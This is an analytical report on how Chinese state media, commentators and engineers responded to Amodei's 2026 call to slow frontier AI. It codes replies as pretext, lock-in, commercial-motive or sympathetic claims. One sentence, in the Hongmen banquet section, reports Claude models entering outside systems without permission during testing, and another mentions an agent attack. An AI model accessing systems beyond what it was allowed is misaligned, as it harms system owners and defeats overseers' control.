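The Global Times commentary appeared in Chinese on Sunday 13 September, with a headline that roughly means "Taking aim at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". Beijing Daily's account on the portal Sina had reposted it by 5:36 that afternoon. Reuters and the Associated Press called it an editorial, while Stan called it a commentary that circulated on WeChat. The repost names no author and credits only the newspaper's social media handle, so the piece may not have the standing of a formal editorial.

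The anonymous writer accurately describes Amodei's requests, which are to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on distillation, and protect model weights. The writer argues that Amodei wants to cut off China's supply of technology first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards. The writer says the "true purpose" is to contain Chinese AI through technological barriers and control over the rules, preserve Washington's dominance, and shut China out of global AI governance.

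This is a very clear pretext claim. Yet the writer also says that rapid progress in AI has indeed brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem for all of humanity. In the last paragraph, the writer uses that risk to argue against Amodei, saying that cutting China out of the industry would make a loss of control more likely and so defeat the purpose of "pacing".

The Global Times commentary should be coded both as claiming that Amodei's plan is a pretext and as engaging sympathetically with the risk. The Reuters report in The Straits Times kept the argument that excluding China would increase the danger but dropped the concession that the danger is real, and Castillo and Chan left out both points. Readers who relied on the agency reports could easily conclude that Global Times regards AI risk as an American invention, which the Chinese text contradicts.

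### "Fearmongering"

On Monday 14 September, a reporter asked about the essay at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. In the remarks that Castillo and Chan quote, he neither names Amodei nor accuses anyone of containing China. Qi gives a longer version in which Guo also calls for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Much of this was stock language, and Mao Ning had used very similar phrases on 9 September when she responded to the distillation advisory.

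It isn't clear what Guo meant by fearmongering. Castillo and Chan present his answer as a response to Amodei's call for curbs on China, which would mean the fear was of China and Guo was objecting to the measures attached to the warnings. Qi presents it as a response to the "slow down" narrative, which would mean he was dismissing the warnings themselves. Neither version shows that Guo saw the warnings as a means of containment, because a person can think a warning is overblown without thinking its purpose is to hold China back. His remark seems better coded as an objection, with a note that its target is uncertain.

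### Six experts in the English edition

Global Times also published two long English articles, each based on comments from three Chinese experts. The first, on 14 September, is mainly about money. The words "hostile" and "groundless" came from Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator. He objected to the measures attached to the slowdown call, arguing that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to restrict China's chips, computing power and models.

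Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain in the short term from portraying AI as more dangerous than it is. He argued that a firm gains political weight and a higher valuation when it looks like "strategic infrastructure". He thought talk of a China threat also served American geopolitical competition, but he warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

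Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and that Amodei wants restrictions on Chinese companies to protect his own. The statement is a borderline case because the alleged commercial motive involves China. But Xiao gives it as a motive for the restrictions, and doesn't say that the safety warning is false or that a slowdown is a trick, so "Objection to attached measures", with a commercial motive noted, fits best. Xiao also wrote the conciliatory essay in Foreign Policy, so a study that used one text from each expert could classify Xiao as a critic or a sympathiser, depending on the text.

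The headline of the 16 September article refers to a "shared push to contain China" and attributes this view to experts. Only one of the three experts Qi quotes clearly says this. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, called the slowdown talk a way to pressure China and stop it closing the gap, and added that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, described a commercial motive. He thought companies cite runaway AI as a "face-saving excuse" for huge investments that have not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, complained about American zero-sum thinking but did not judge the safety concern in the remarks quoted.

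By then senior American politicians had publicly opposed a moratorium, also citing China. If slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, the complaint is about American policy in general and is very weak evidence of how these experts regard AI safety.

The experts are also not a representative sample of Chinese specialists. Four of the six are telecommunications commentators or trade researchers. The first three commented on the Sunday, a day after a long essay had come out in English.

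### Hu Xijin's cage

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, is much harder to classify. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (roughly, "Amodei wants to make the frontier AI slowdown a cage for China's AI"), Hu (2026) writes that he believes Amodei does want to remove the risks of AI by slowing it down. Hu treats those risks as real, saying that nearly everyone he knows who uses the AI agent OpenClaw installs it on a separate computer for fear that it will steal their bank passwords.

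But Hu also says that Amodei openly aims to make the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI, and that he is using it to pursue two goals at once.

Hu's piece doesn't fit the pretext code, because he grants the motive that a pretext claim denies. His complaint goes further than an objection to attached measures, though one could call it that because his evidence consists largely of Amodei's requests on chips, distillation and weights. He describes the slowdown itself as the cage, and he thinks American companies need Chinese AI to slow down too, because its low prices are drawing customers away from their expensive models.

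Only the lock-in code remains, and it fits imperfectly because a lock-in claim leaves out motive, while Hu asserts two motives, one honest and one hostile. It makes sense to code the piece as a lock-in claim, record the alleged intent separately, and check whether the overall result changes if cases like this one move to another code. It is natural for a Chinese reader to see mixed motives in this essay, so there could be many such cases.

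In his piece of the previous evening, Hu argued that "pacing" means that Americans set the tempo and others follow, which is a straightforward lock-in claim. Much of his anger was about other Americans, including an analyst who, he said, had discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres. He was also less generous to Amodei than he would be less than a day later, when he vouched for Amodei's wish to reduce the risk. In the earlier piece, he argued that Amodei had run into a problem he couldn't solve, rather than suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility to humanity.

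The second piece also contains a hint about other people's opinions. Hu begins by saying that some people in technology circles have followed Amodei's reasoning and see the slowdown as protection for humanity. He says he respects them but wants to warn them. He gives no names or numbers, but he is a nationalist commentator with no obvious reason to invent agreement with Amodei, and he had seen enough of it to think it needed a rebuttal.

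The table gives the main code for each reply to the essay, including the Guancha article.

| Date (September) | Reply | Language | Main code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Global Times commentary | Chinese | Pretext claim |
| 13 | Hu, first piece | Chinese | Lock-in claim |
| 14 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Chinese | Objection to attached measures (target uncertain) |
| 14 | Global Times, three experts | English | Commercial-motive claim |
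| 14 | Guancha | Chinese | Objection to attached measures |
| 14 | Hu, second piece | Chinese | Lock-in claim, with hostile intent alleged |
| 16 | Qi, three experts | English | Pretext claim (one expert of three) |

Four of the seven replies describe the slowdown call as a means of containing China, but all four come from Global Times or its former editor. The only government body among the seven made a milder complaint. The four-in-seven share also can't be used to estimate how common the view is in state media, because these are the replies that attracted attention, and hostile replies attract more.

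### Chinese and English versions

Global Times made its bluntest pretext claim first in Chinese, for readers at home, and Hu wrote both of his pieces in Chinese. This counts against the idea that Chinese outlets produce the containment reading mainly for foreign readers. The first English article led with commercial motives and relied heavily on Western critics, quoting the BBC, The Atlantic and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. An argument that Americans already make about their own companies is probably more persuasive to foreigners than one about Washington's hegemony.

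The tone differs as well, partly because one piece is a commentary and the other a news report. The Chinese commentary is short and sarcastic, and begins by likening the slowdown to China's campaign against "involution", the local term for ruinous competition. The English article is longer and attributes its criticism to named experts, then ends with a section on China's contribution to AI governance. The contrast in claims didn't last, because the English edition had published its own claim of a pretext by 16 September.

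The Commerce Ministry's statement is unrelated to the essay, but it allows a cleaner comparison because Xinhua published the same remarks in Chinese and English within an hour. The English version, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), is shorter and leaves out some of the sharpest lines. It omits the spokesperson's accusations that Washington ties the interests of particular companies and investors to national security, and that some American AI firms impose unfair terms on users in whole regions. It also omits a remark that the industry has reached a stage at which new risks keep emerging. A coder who read only the English would find less hostility to American companies and less acknowledgement of risk.

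The English version also has "suppress" where the Chinese has *eya* (遏压), which combines the first character of *ezhi* ("contain") with one meaning "press down". Searching the Chinese for *ezhi* or the English for "contain" would miss this wording.

Global Times also changed Amodei's meaning in English by shortening a quotation. Castillo and Chan report that Amodei called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Global Times wrote that he described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The cut removes the insult and makes Amodei appear to rank China ahead of the United States. Evidently, English-language state media also soften what Western authors write about China, as do Chinese-language outlets and cautious bloggers.

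### A summit ten days away

Guo was answering a reporter's question, so his remarks show what the ministry was prepared to say, but not that officials were preoccupied with the essay or would have raised it themselves. If the reporter had asked whether AI might escape human control, he might have given a quotable line about the need for safety. Press conference answers are good evidence of the government's public position, but they don't reliably show how strongly anyone holds it.

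The timing also makes these responses harder to interpret. President Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, ten days after Guo spoke, and AI governance was among the expected topics. The two governments also planned to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI in the middle of the month, according to Reuters' sources cited by The Straits Times. A diplomat has reason to be bland before such talks, so Guo's mildness may conceal a harsher view inside the ministry. A newspaper is freer to attack chip controls, and doing so just before a negotiation could help Beijing even if Chinese officials were seriously worried about AI.

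Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Castillo and Chan that Beijing's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. A government can ask that without doubting the danger, and China's state security minister was himself calling for faster work on AI risks. It is therefore impossible to tell from the public replies which officials consider safety a pretext and which take it seriously but want better terms. Repeating the exercise at a quieter time would help, since a bargaining position should change with diplomatic events more than a settled belief would.

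Republication is a simpler problem, but it can distort a count more. A search for hostile Chinese reactions would turn up at least eight items that derive from two Global Times texts. Four are the Chinese commentary itself, the Beijing Daily repost, and the reports by Reuters and the Associated Press. Another three are the English article of 14 September and its later appearances on People's Daily Online, the party newspaper's website, and in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The eighth, Stan's article, draws on both texts. Treating the eight as independent would mean counting one newspaper's view repeatedly, sometimes under the name of a more authoritative publication.

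Beijing Daily's editors chose to repost the commentary, which suggests that they considered its claim acceptable and worth spreading. But a repost doesn't show that another person has read Amodei and come to the same conclusion.

Headlines can also change when outlets republish an article. Sputnik's editors kept "hostile" and "groundless" but dropped the phrase about commercial interests, so a coder working from titles would give the same article two different codes. The French broadcaster RFI published a factual summary of the essay, which says that Amodei had proposed talks with China comparable to the Cold War arms limitation talks. Aboluowang, an overseas Chinese site hostile to the Communist Party, went further than Sputnik and ran RFI's summary as *他存心置北京于死地* (2026), "He is out to destroy Beijing". In a keyword search, this headline would look like a furious mainland reaction, although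 it came from the party's opponents.

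## The technology press and policy specialists on the same call

Chinese technology writers and policy specialists seem to have been less hostile to Amodei's essay than Global Times was. For the Carnegie Endowment's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) examined official statements and the technology and business press, and talked to people in China's AI policy community. They conclude that much of the technical and policy community met the call for a slowdown with scepticism, rather than the outright rejection that some observers had inferred from the official replies.

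Many of the sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that his plan was feasible. Much of the press coverage was fairly factual and reported what American executives had said. In conversation, some influential specialists expressed growing concern about the most advanced models and an interest in "pacing", the deliberate slowing of their development. But Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing".

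They state these findings in words such as "much", "many" and "some", without percentages, and don't say with the findings how they chose the articles or how many people they talked to. Specialists who talk to an American think tank probably favour cooperation with Americans more than their colleagues do, so the conversations may make the community look more open to pacing than it is. But people can also say things in private that they would avoid saying on a stage in Beijing.

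People can doubt Amodei's motives without seeing his plan as a means of containment. The people Sheehan and Zhuang describe as doubting his motives could be making commercial-motive claims or pretext claims, so even a percentage for that group wouldn't show how common the containment reading is. Doubts about feasibility fit best under neutral or sympathetic engagement, not containment, because someone who asks how two rival governments could verify a slowdown is at least treating it as a proposal.

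Sheehan and Zhuang do add one hostile item from the state media, a China Daily editorial, so nobody can cite silence from that newspaper as evidence against a coordinated campaign. They say China Daily and Global Times both presented Amodei's plan as a thinly veiled attempt to exclude China from international AI governance. The containment reading therefore wasn't confined to Global Times and its former editor, although both newspapers belong to the state.

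### The silence in July

In June and July 2026, before the essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, several Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said publicly that safety might require slowing down. Sheehan and Zhuang found some coverage of these statements in mainstream Chinese media, but no official response and no major policy debate. In September, by contrast, the Foreign Ministry and the state media replied within days.

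The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Its 1,171 signatories write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't name China or ask for export controls. Amodei was among them, according to Phoenix's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), a news report on the statement. He had therefore already backed a call for pacing in July without drawing an official reply.

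Chinese media covered the statement. Phoenix's technology report on the morning of 29 July included Altman's concern that pacing might look like collusion between the leading companies. *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), on Phoenix's finance channel, condensed a Bloomberg story into a few paragraphs without comment.

Huxiu, a business and technology site, republished two longer articles from WeChat accounts that morning. *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告。* (2026) explains that human delays, such as meetings and sleep, have always limited the speed of AI research, and that automation could remove this limit. According to Huxiu's summary of the article, regulation would help large companies defend their position, but the signatories really are seeing capabilities grow faster than people can check them. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) also covers the opposition, including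 Mark Zuckerberg's objection and the suspicion of some academics and engineers that front-runners who had fallen behind wanted to change the rules. Neither Phoenix's reports nor Huxiu's summaries present the statement as aimed at China.

Four articles are far too few to show that nobody in China read the July statement as containment, but they make it unlikely that officials kept quiet because the news hadn't reached China.

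The obvious difference in September was that Amodei named the Chinese Communist Party as the main rival America had to stay ahead of, and asked for curbs on China's AI. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that when a technical proposal comes with an attack on the party, the party will always answer the attack. They found that the official replies touched only lightly on pacing itself.

Earlier state media coverage also supports this explanation. On 25 June, about a month before the employees' statement, People's Daily Online accused American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation, in *AI for Good* (2026). Editors could have used the same argument against the statement in July, but Sheehan and Zhuang report no such attack.

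The other piece of evidence is Hu Xijin's column of 14 September. Hu remarked that even Altman had not publicly criticised China's open-source models, whereas Amodei had made himself the champion of the fight against them. Altman had endorsed a slowdown on the same day as Amodei, so timing can't explain why they were treated differently. Hu is only one commentator, but he was one of the essay's angriest critics, and he distinguished Amodei from Altman by Amodei's attitude to China.

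But several other things had also changed by September. Amodei proposed steps towards a slowdown, while the employees had asked only for the tools that would make one possible. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, backed the idea within a day, which made it much bigger news.

Relations over AI had also worsened. In a column published on 9 September, three days before the essay, Hu listed what had alarmed him over the previous week or so. He cited the distillation advisory, the talk of strikes on Chinese data centres, and remarks by two American officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that there would be no tomorrow if China won in AI, and the deputy director of the CIA had called private Chinese technology companies legitimate targets for espionage. Hu was already urging Beijing to answer American sanctions in kind, so his anger at Amodei a few days later was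 partly anger at Washington.

Pacing was also becoming a diplomatic question. Shortly before the essay, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had urged both governments to discuss pacing in their September talks on AI. Chinese officials therefore had a stronger reason to state a position than they had in July. Another possibility is simply that no reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the employees' statement.

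Too much changed between the two dates to tell which change mattered most. The passages about China are still the best explanation for what the official critics wrote, because those were the passages they attacked. The quarrels of early September and the coming summit may explain why they replied so quickly and so loudly. The July silence doesn't establish that officials approved of pacing, since an official who says nothing about a foreign petition may agree with it, distrust it or never have read it.

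### The Hongmen banquet

On 17 September Huxiu ran a much more hostile article titled *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (roughly, "Behind the hidden war over America's AI slowdown, another Hongmen banquet for China"). The Hongmen banquet was a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed, and the phrase now means a trap disguised as an invitation. A coder who read only the title would probably record it as a pretext claim by the technology press.

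Both parts of that entry would be doubtful. The author, Li Yuhua, is a columnist for Guancha. Sina carried the column under Guancha's name before eight that morning, and Huxiu took it from a WeChat account in the afternoon. The article should count once, as Guancha commentary. But Huxiu's editors chose to republish it, which is slight evidence that they thought it would interest business readers.

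Li spends most of the column on American companies and investors, each with a different interest in the argument. The last row of the table is based on Huxiu's summary of the column.

| Subject | Li's argument | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It wants its own safety work to become the industry standard | Commercial-motive claim |
| OpenAI | A joint slowdown would postpone its next round of spending without costing it the lead | Commercial-motive claim |
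| Musk | xAI would have time to catch up while SpaceX went on selling computing power | Commercial-motive claim |
| David Sacks and venture capital | They oppose a slowdown because expensive safety rules would shut out new companies | None, as it concerns opponents of the call |
| President Trump | He uses the rivalry with China to suppress the debate at home | None, for the same reason |
| China | American standards could become international rules that limit its room to catch up | Lock-in claim |

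The argument about Anthropic is the most detailed. Li notes that the company has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and that it has taken the full capacity of a data centre equivalent to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Investors were discussing a stock market valuation of about $2 trillion, although the company's annualised revenue in May was about $47 billion. Li infers that Anthropic can't afford a general fall in demand for AI. But if all the leading companies released new models less often, Anthropic could earn money from its existing models for longer and would face less pressure to pay for new ones.

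Many American investors could have written this, and the argument doesn't assume that the danger is imaginary. Li accepts that the summer's events gave Anthropic's warnings new support, citing the OpenAI agents' attack and several cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission during testing.

Li describes the trap only when discussing China. In Huxiu's summary, Amodei reasons that the United States can slow down a little for safety as long as China doesn't narrow the gap. A joint slowdown would probably rely on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, for which American companies already have standards. China would then have to join on those terms or take the blame for refusing to share responsibility for global safety.

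This is a lock-in claim. In its heading for the passage, Huxiu goes further and says the United States intends to turn the slowdown into an advantage over China. As with Hu's column about the cage, a coder should record the alleged intent separately.

The claim about intent is the weakest part of the argument, because a trap has to be deliberate. By Li's own account, the companies want different things and the president is fighting the whole idea. The lock-in claim doesn't depend on intent, since whoever leads an industry tends to write its first technical standards, and latecomers have to follow them.

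### Sceptics and rejecters

Guancha published three different positions, so no single article can be taken as representative of it. Its article of 14 September mainly objected to the measures Amodei wanted against China. The next day, the introduction to another article criticised both supporters and opponents of a slowdown for treating technology as an end in itself and forgetting the people it should serve. Li's column followed two days later.

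An interview that Huxiu republished on 13 October is a good example of the scepticism that Sheehan and Zhuang describe. According to Huxiu's title, *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环*, the Japanese prime minister's refusal to follow Trump in renaming AI "superintelligence" exposes the shakiest part of America's safety narrative. But most of the article comes from a podcast by the magazine Wenhua Zongheng, which interviewed Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

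Huang grants that Amodei and Altman have always believed AI is dangerous and may be hard to control. He thinks they also believe that people like themselves, with technical knowledge and high morals, should therefore be in charge of it. He guesses that Anthropic had run into something in training that its own staff could hardly understand. Huxiu sums up the call for a slowdown as a contest over who defines AI safety, in which genuine concern is mixed with commercial competition.

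The interview also covers feasibility. American laboratories continue to train and release new models, and both parties in Washington insist on staying ahead of China. Verification would be difficult and would affect each country's control of its own technology. According to the summary, the only cooperation to expect is therefore voluntary, such as warnings about malicious use and unusual incidents, and exchanges between scientists. That is close to what the two governments had just agreed. Channing Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Trump–Xi summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreement to slow down.

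Huang doubts both the motive and the plan, but this argument does not depend on AI safety being meant to contain China. Despite the title, the main code should be neutral or sympathetic engagement, with the passage about competition coded as a commercial-motive claim.

Outright rejection does exist among senior specialists. On 2 December, two weeks after Sheehan and Zhuang published their study, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He argued against restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy instead, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

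A sceptic like Huang might support a slowdown if it could be verified, but Gao would still object because he thinks development should come first. So Sheehan and Zhuang's contrast between scepticism and rejection needs qualifying, at least for what prominent advisers say in public. Yet in the remarks Faisal quotes, Gao doesn't accuse anyone of trying to hold China back. Rejecting a slowdown is different from seeing it as containment, and a survey that asked only whether Chinese experts support a slowdown wouldn't distinguish the two.

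A Chinese specialist might reject pacing for several reasons other than suspicion of a plot. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A company in that position has little to gain from stopping to do the work itself. Thompson also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge through robots and contact with the physical world. People who expect this are less likely to fear that software will suddenly start improving itself very fast, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

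Lee adds that officials mainly argue about a different trade-off, between the party's control over information and how fast industry adopts AI. She thinks specialists in the risks of the most advanced models have far less influence than the security and industrial ministries. These are outside observers' impressions, so they can't show how many Chinese specialists oppose a slowdown for each reason. But they make it unsafe to assume that someone who opposes a slowdown sees Western AI safety as a means of containment.

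## Engineers and online forums

While officials and columnists were answering Amodei, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, reached the top of Zhihu's trending list. It became known for one line, in which Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post as a whole is much weaker evidence than that line alone that Chinese engineers share the hostility of Global Times.

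### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu published the post on his personal WeChat account at 00:26 China time on 14 September 2026. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and had just finished an important one for DeepSeek's V4.1 model. Long Yue of Wallstreetcn reproduced the text in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏* (roughly, "Long post by core DeepSeek engineer floods social media"). Most of the post is about losing a craft that Liu loves.

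Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. The better he does his job, the faster DeepSeek can train new models, and the sooner those models will replace him. He carries on partly because he enjoys the work and partly because other companies' models would improve even if he stopped. He expects to stay employed, but as a "mecha pilot" who directs AI agents.

Liu says that students who let AI do their assignments may never learn to design a system, and that bad engineers can use it to write bad code several times faster. He also asks whether power will come to matter more than skill or intelligence. Society might approach communism, with much higher living standards, or resemble the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control most resources and ordinary people have only weak AI. He thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the best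 AI, and he doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it.

Liu takes the dangers of AI seriously, although his concerns differ somewhat from those in Amodei's essay. He worries more about lost skills and concentrated power than about AI escaping human control. He also describes AI development as an arms race that nobody can leave on their own, which is close to what the American employees wrote in July. But he never mentions the slowdown call, export controls or China, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic of inventing or exaggerating a danger.

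The post should therefore be coded as sympathetic engagement with the risk, with a separate note of Liu's hostility to Anthropic. The lock-in code does not fit because, although Liu fears that one company might stay ahead forever, he does not attribute that lead to safety rules. An American supporter of open-source AI could make the same argument.

Liu doesn't explain in the post why he distrusts Anthropic more than OpenAI, but in a follow-up on 15 September he calls Anthropic a company he has never much liked. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, thinks Liu probably saw the comparison as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. National resentment may well have played a part, but anyone classifying the post can only record what Liu wrote.

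Chen Deli, a senior researcher also at DeepSeek, had already warned the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen about AI's "dangerous" effects on society. Thorbecke (2025) noted in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that the warning stood out because the company rarely makes public statements. Chang, a reporter for the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, adds that Chen wanted companies to disclose which jobs were likely to disappear. Both researchers were mainly concerned with work and social order, so their warnings show that some engineers take AI's dangers seriously, but not that they share Anthropic's particular fears.

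### Retellings

By 16 September, other writers had credited Liu's post with arguments it didn't contain. The clearest case is *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* (the first half means "I hope the one who overthrows me is me"), a column by the technology account Zimubang on the news site DoNews. The columnist says Liu attacked the "slowdown consensus" of Amodei and Altman, and argues that slowing down protects the leader but is suicide for anyone trying to catch up.

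This lock-in claim is the columnist's. Liu had written only that his own slacking off wouldn't save his craft. A researcher who read the DoNews column without checking Liu's post would attribute the claim to a DeepSeek engineer, which would be a much more striking finding than a lock-in claim by a technology columnist.

Guancha asked in a headline whether Liu was hitting back at Anthropic. Its commentary, carried by the portal NetEase as *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), quotes an unnamed commenter who said that Chinese models had begun their counterattack and had sent an engineer instead of the public relations department. But the commentary then spends several paragraphs on a complaint about Anthropic as a supplier, which again is not a containment reading. The complaint is that Anthropic keeps customers' prompts and the models' answers for 30 days, which has led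 some American companies to restrict their own use of its Claude models.

Some foreign headlines changed the meaning further. RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, told its Spanish readers that a DeepSeek engineer was warning of an AI monopoly in the United States, although Liu had named two companies and no country. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ*, opened with Hitler and attributed the comparison to people "at DeepSeek". Yang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* that Liu had said the views were his own and not his employer's. The South Korean site inews24 also put Hitler in its headline, and its reporter wrote that Liu was warning against control by a few companies "such as DeepSeek", which is nearly the opposite of his point.

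At least one Chinese account toned down Liu's words. *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026), published on Phoenix by the account Sanyan Caijing, changed Anthropic and OpenAI to "some foreign AI companies" and Hitler to "extreme forces". It softened an insult to an American company, whereas Chinese summaries of Western essays usually left out insults to the Communist Party. The article included Liu's full text only as an image, so a keyword search would find the mild version and miss the original.

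### The comments

The post drew more than 100,000 reads on WeChat. Zhang reports sympathetic coverage by Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai, and describes users' comments on Zhihu, the social app Xiaohongshu and the post itself as "overwhelmingly supportive". Users praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision", dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism, and called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

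Zhang concludes that the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to see it as "motivated by nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology". According to Zhang, Chinese technologists grew up in an international culture and believed until recently that they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. They are now furious to find that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. If this is right, the containment view may be spreading among people who once had good reason to reject it.

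The comments that Zhang quotes are weaker evidence than that. None of them describes safety as a way to hold China back. The charge of alarmism, like Guo's remark about "fearmongering", doesn't specify Amodei's motive. "Techno-fascist" could refer to his views on China or to the power of big technology companies, which was Liu's subject. Other comments may have described safety as a way to hold China back, but Zhang gives no count, and the post by Liu that users supported doesn't make that claim.

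Zhang also recalls a conversation in Seoul that summer with a Chinese man who had worked around AI researchers for years. Zhang explained that Amodei sincerely wants democracies to lead in AI because he expects the technology to bring enormous power. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really the only reason. He apparently had no settled theory about Anthropic, hostile or otherwise, although he is only one person.

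In the follow-up, Liu describes a more mixed response from his readers. He writes that the top-ranked answers on Zhihu showed a fairly good understanding of what he meant. Many commenters on WeChat were arguing about whether Anthropic or DeepSeek was more open, and people on Xiaohongshu were already writing that DeepSeek had struck back. Many readers shared his nostalgia for writing code by hand, but most concentrated on the last passage, which he describes as stray thoughts.

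Once his post had become news about his employer, he had an obvious reason to play down the politics. But he didn't withdraw the argument, and he repeated his hope that DeepSeek, or another company committed to openness, would build the most powerful AI before "certain companies" did.

Even an exact count of the comments wouldn't show what Chinese engineers think, because most readers never comment, and their views may differ from those of the readers who do. WeChat also lets account owners choose which comments to display, so those under the post may over-represent Liu's admirers.

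Popularity distorts the picture further. Platforms generally promote what people react to, and the Hitler comparison gives readers far more to react to than a paragraph about students' homework. Journalists then choose from posts that are already popular. A reporter writing about AI and geopolitics has more reason to quote the user who called Anthropic "barely human" than one who misses writing kernels. The top Zhihu answers suggest that popularity doesn't always favour anger, but it may still make the angry Zhihu thread about *AI 2027* look more representative than it is.

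Moderation is harder to allow for, since nobody outside the platforms can see which posts are missing. Zhihu users may look more united against Amodei than they are, because attacking him is safer than defending what he wrote about the Chinese government. A user who only agreed that AI could escape human control would have much less to fear.

Liu's post shows how uncertain such judgments are. After a sentence about communism, he wrote that he would stop there in case the post didn't pass review. Wallstreetcn's copy lacks this aside and has an asterisk in place of one character in both "Hitler" and "atomic bomb". Either Liu or an editor may have made these changes. The original post was still online when Zhang checked on 18 September. Liu later said he had written the aside because he didn't know enough to discuss communism, and complained that some readers had imagined strict censorship.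 His explanation may be true, but he gave it in a public WeChat post, where he could hardly have said anything else.

### An earlier rebuttal

Chinese engineers were already angry with Amodei in early 2025, well before he called for a slowdown. That January, he wrote an essay defending export controls on chips after DeepSeek's sudden success. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* is by a policy specialist who belongs to several WeChat groups of AI engineers and investors. The specialist published an English version of an unnamed engineer's reply to Amodei. The reply had been widely shared and praised.

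The engineer argues that export controls may delay some Chinese breakthroughs in the short term but will eventually fail, because complex supply chains, international capital and China's own chips will make it impossible to isolate the country. The engineer also argues that any well-funded team could have matched DeepSeek by combining known methods for making models cheaper and better at reasoning. The engineer thinks AI resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, so no single country can monopolise it.

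The engineer never called safety a cover for these controls. The reply is best read as an objection to measures attached to safety, though even that overstates its connection to safety, because Amodei's essay was mainly about chips and competition. Another engineer in the groups came closer to the containment view, listing Altman, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Alexandr Wang as people calling for restrictions on China's AI industry and saying the issue was now politics and "picking sides". But this engineer also objected to the restrictions, not to warnings that AI is dangerous.

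According to Geopolitechs, many people in the groups thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong, only small-minded and selective with the facts. Geopolitechs gives this moderate opinion one sentence but quotes the sharper remarks in full. Some commentators also looked for a business motive. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, which appears to be a translation from Chinese, suggests that Amodei was preparing the ground for Anthropic's next products, as the company had not yet released a reasoning model.

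The second engineer also said the idealistic pursuit of AI was "long gone". Some of the disillusionment Zhang describes therefore began with chips, at least a year and a half before the slowdown call. This makes it more likely that engineers' anger at Anthropic in September 2026 came largely from its support for restrictions rather than from a general theory about AI safety.

### Indifference and optimism

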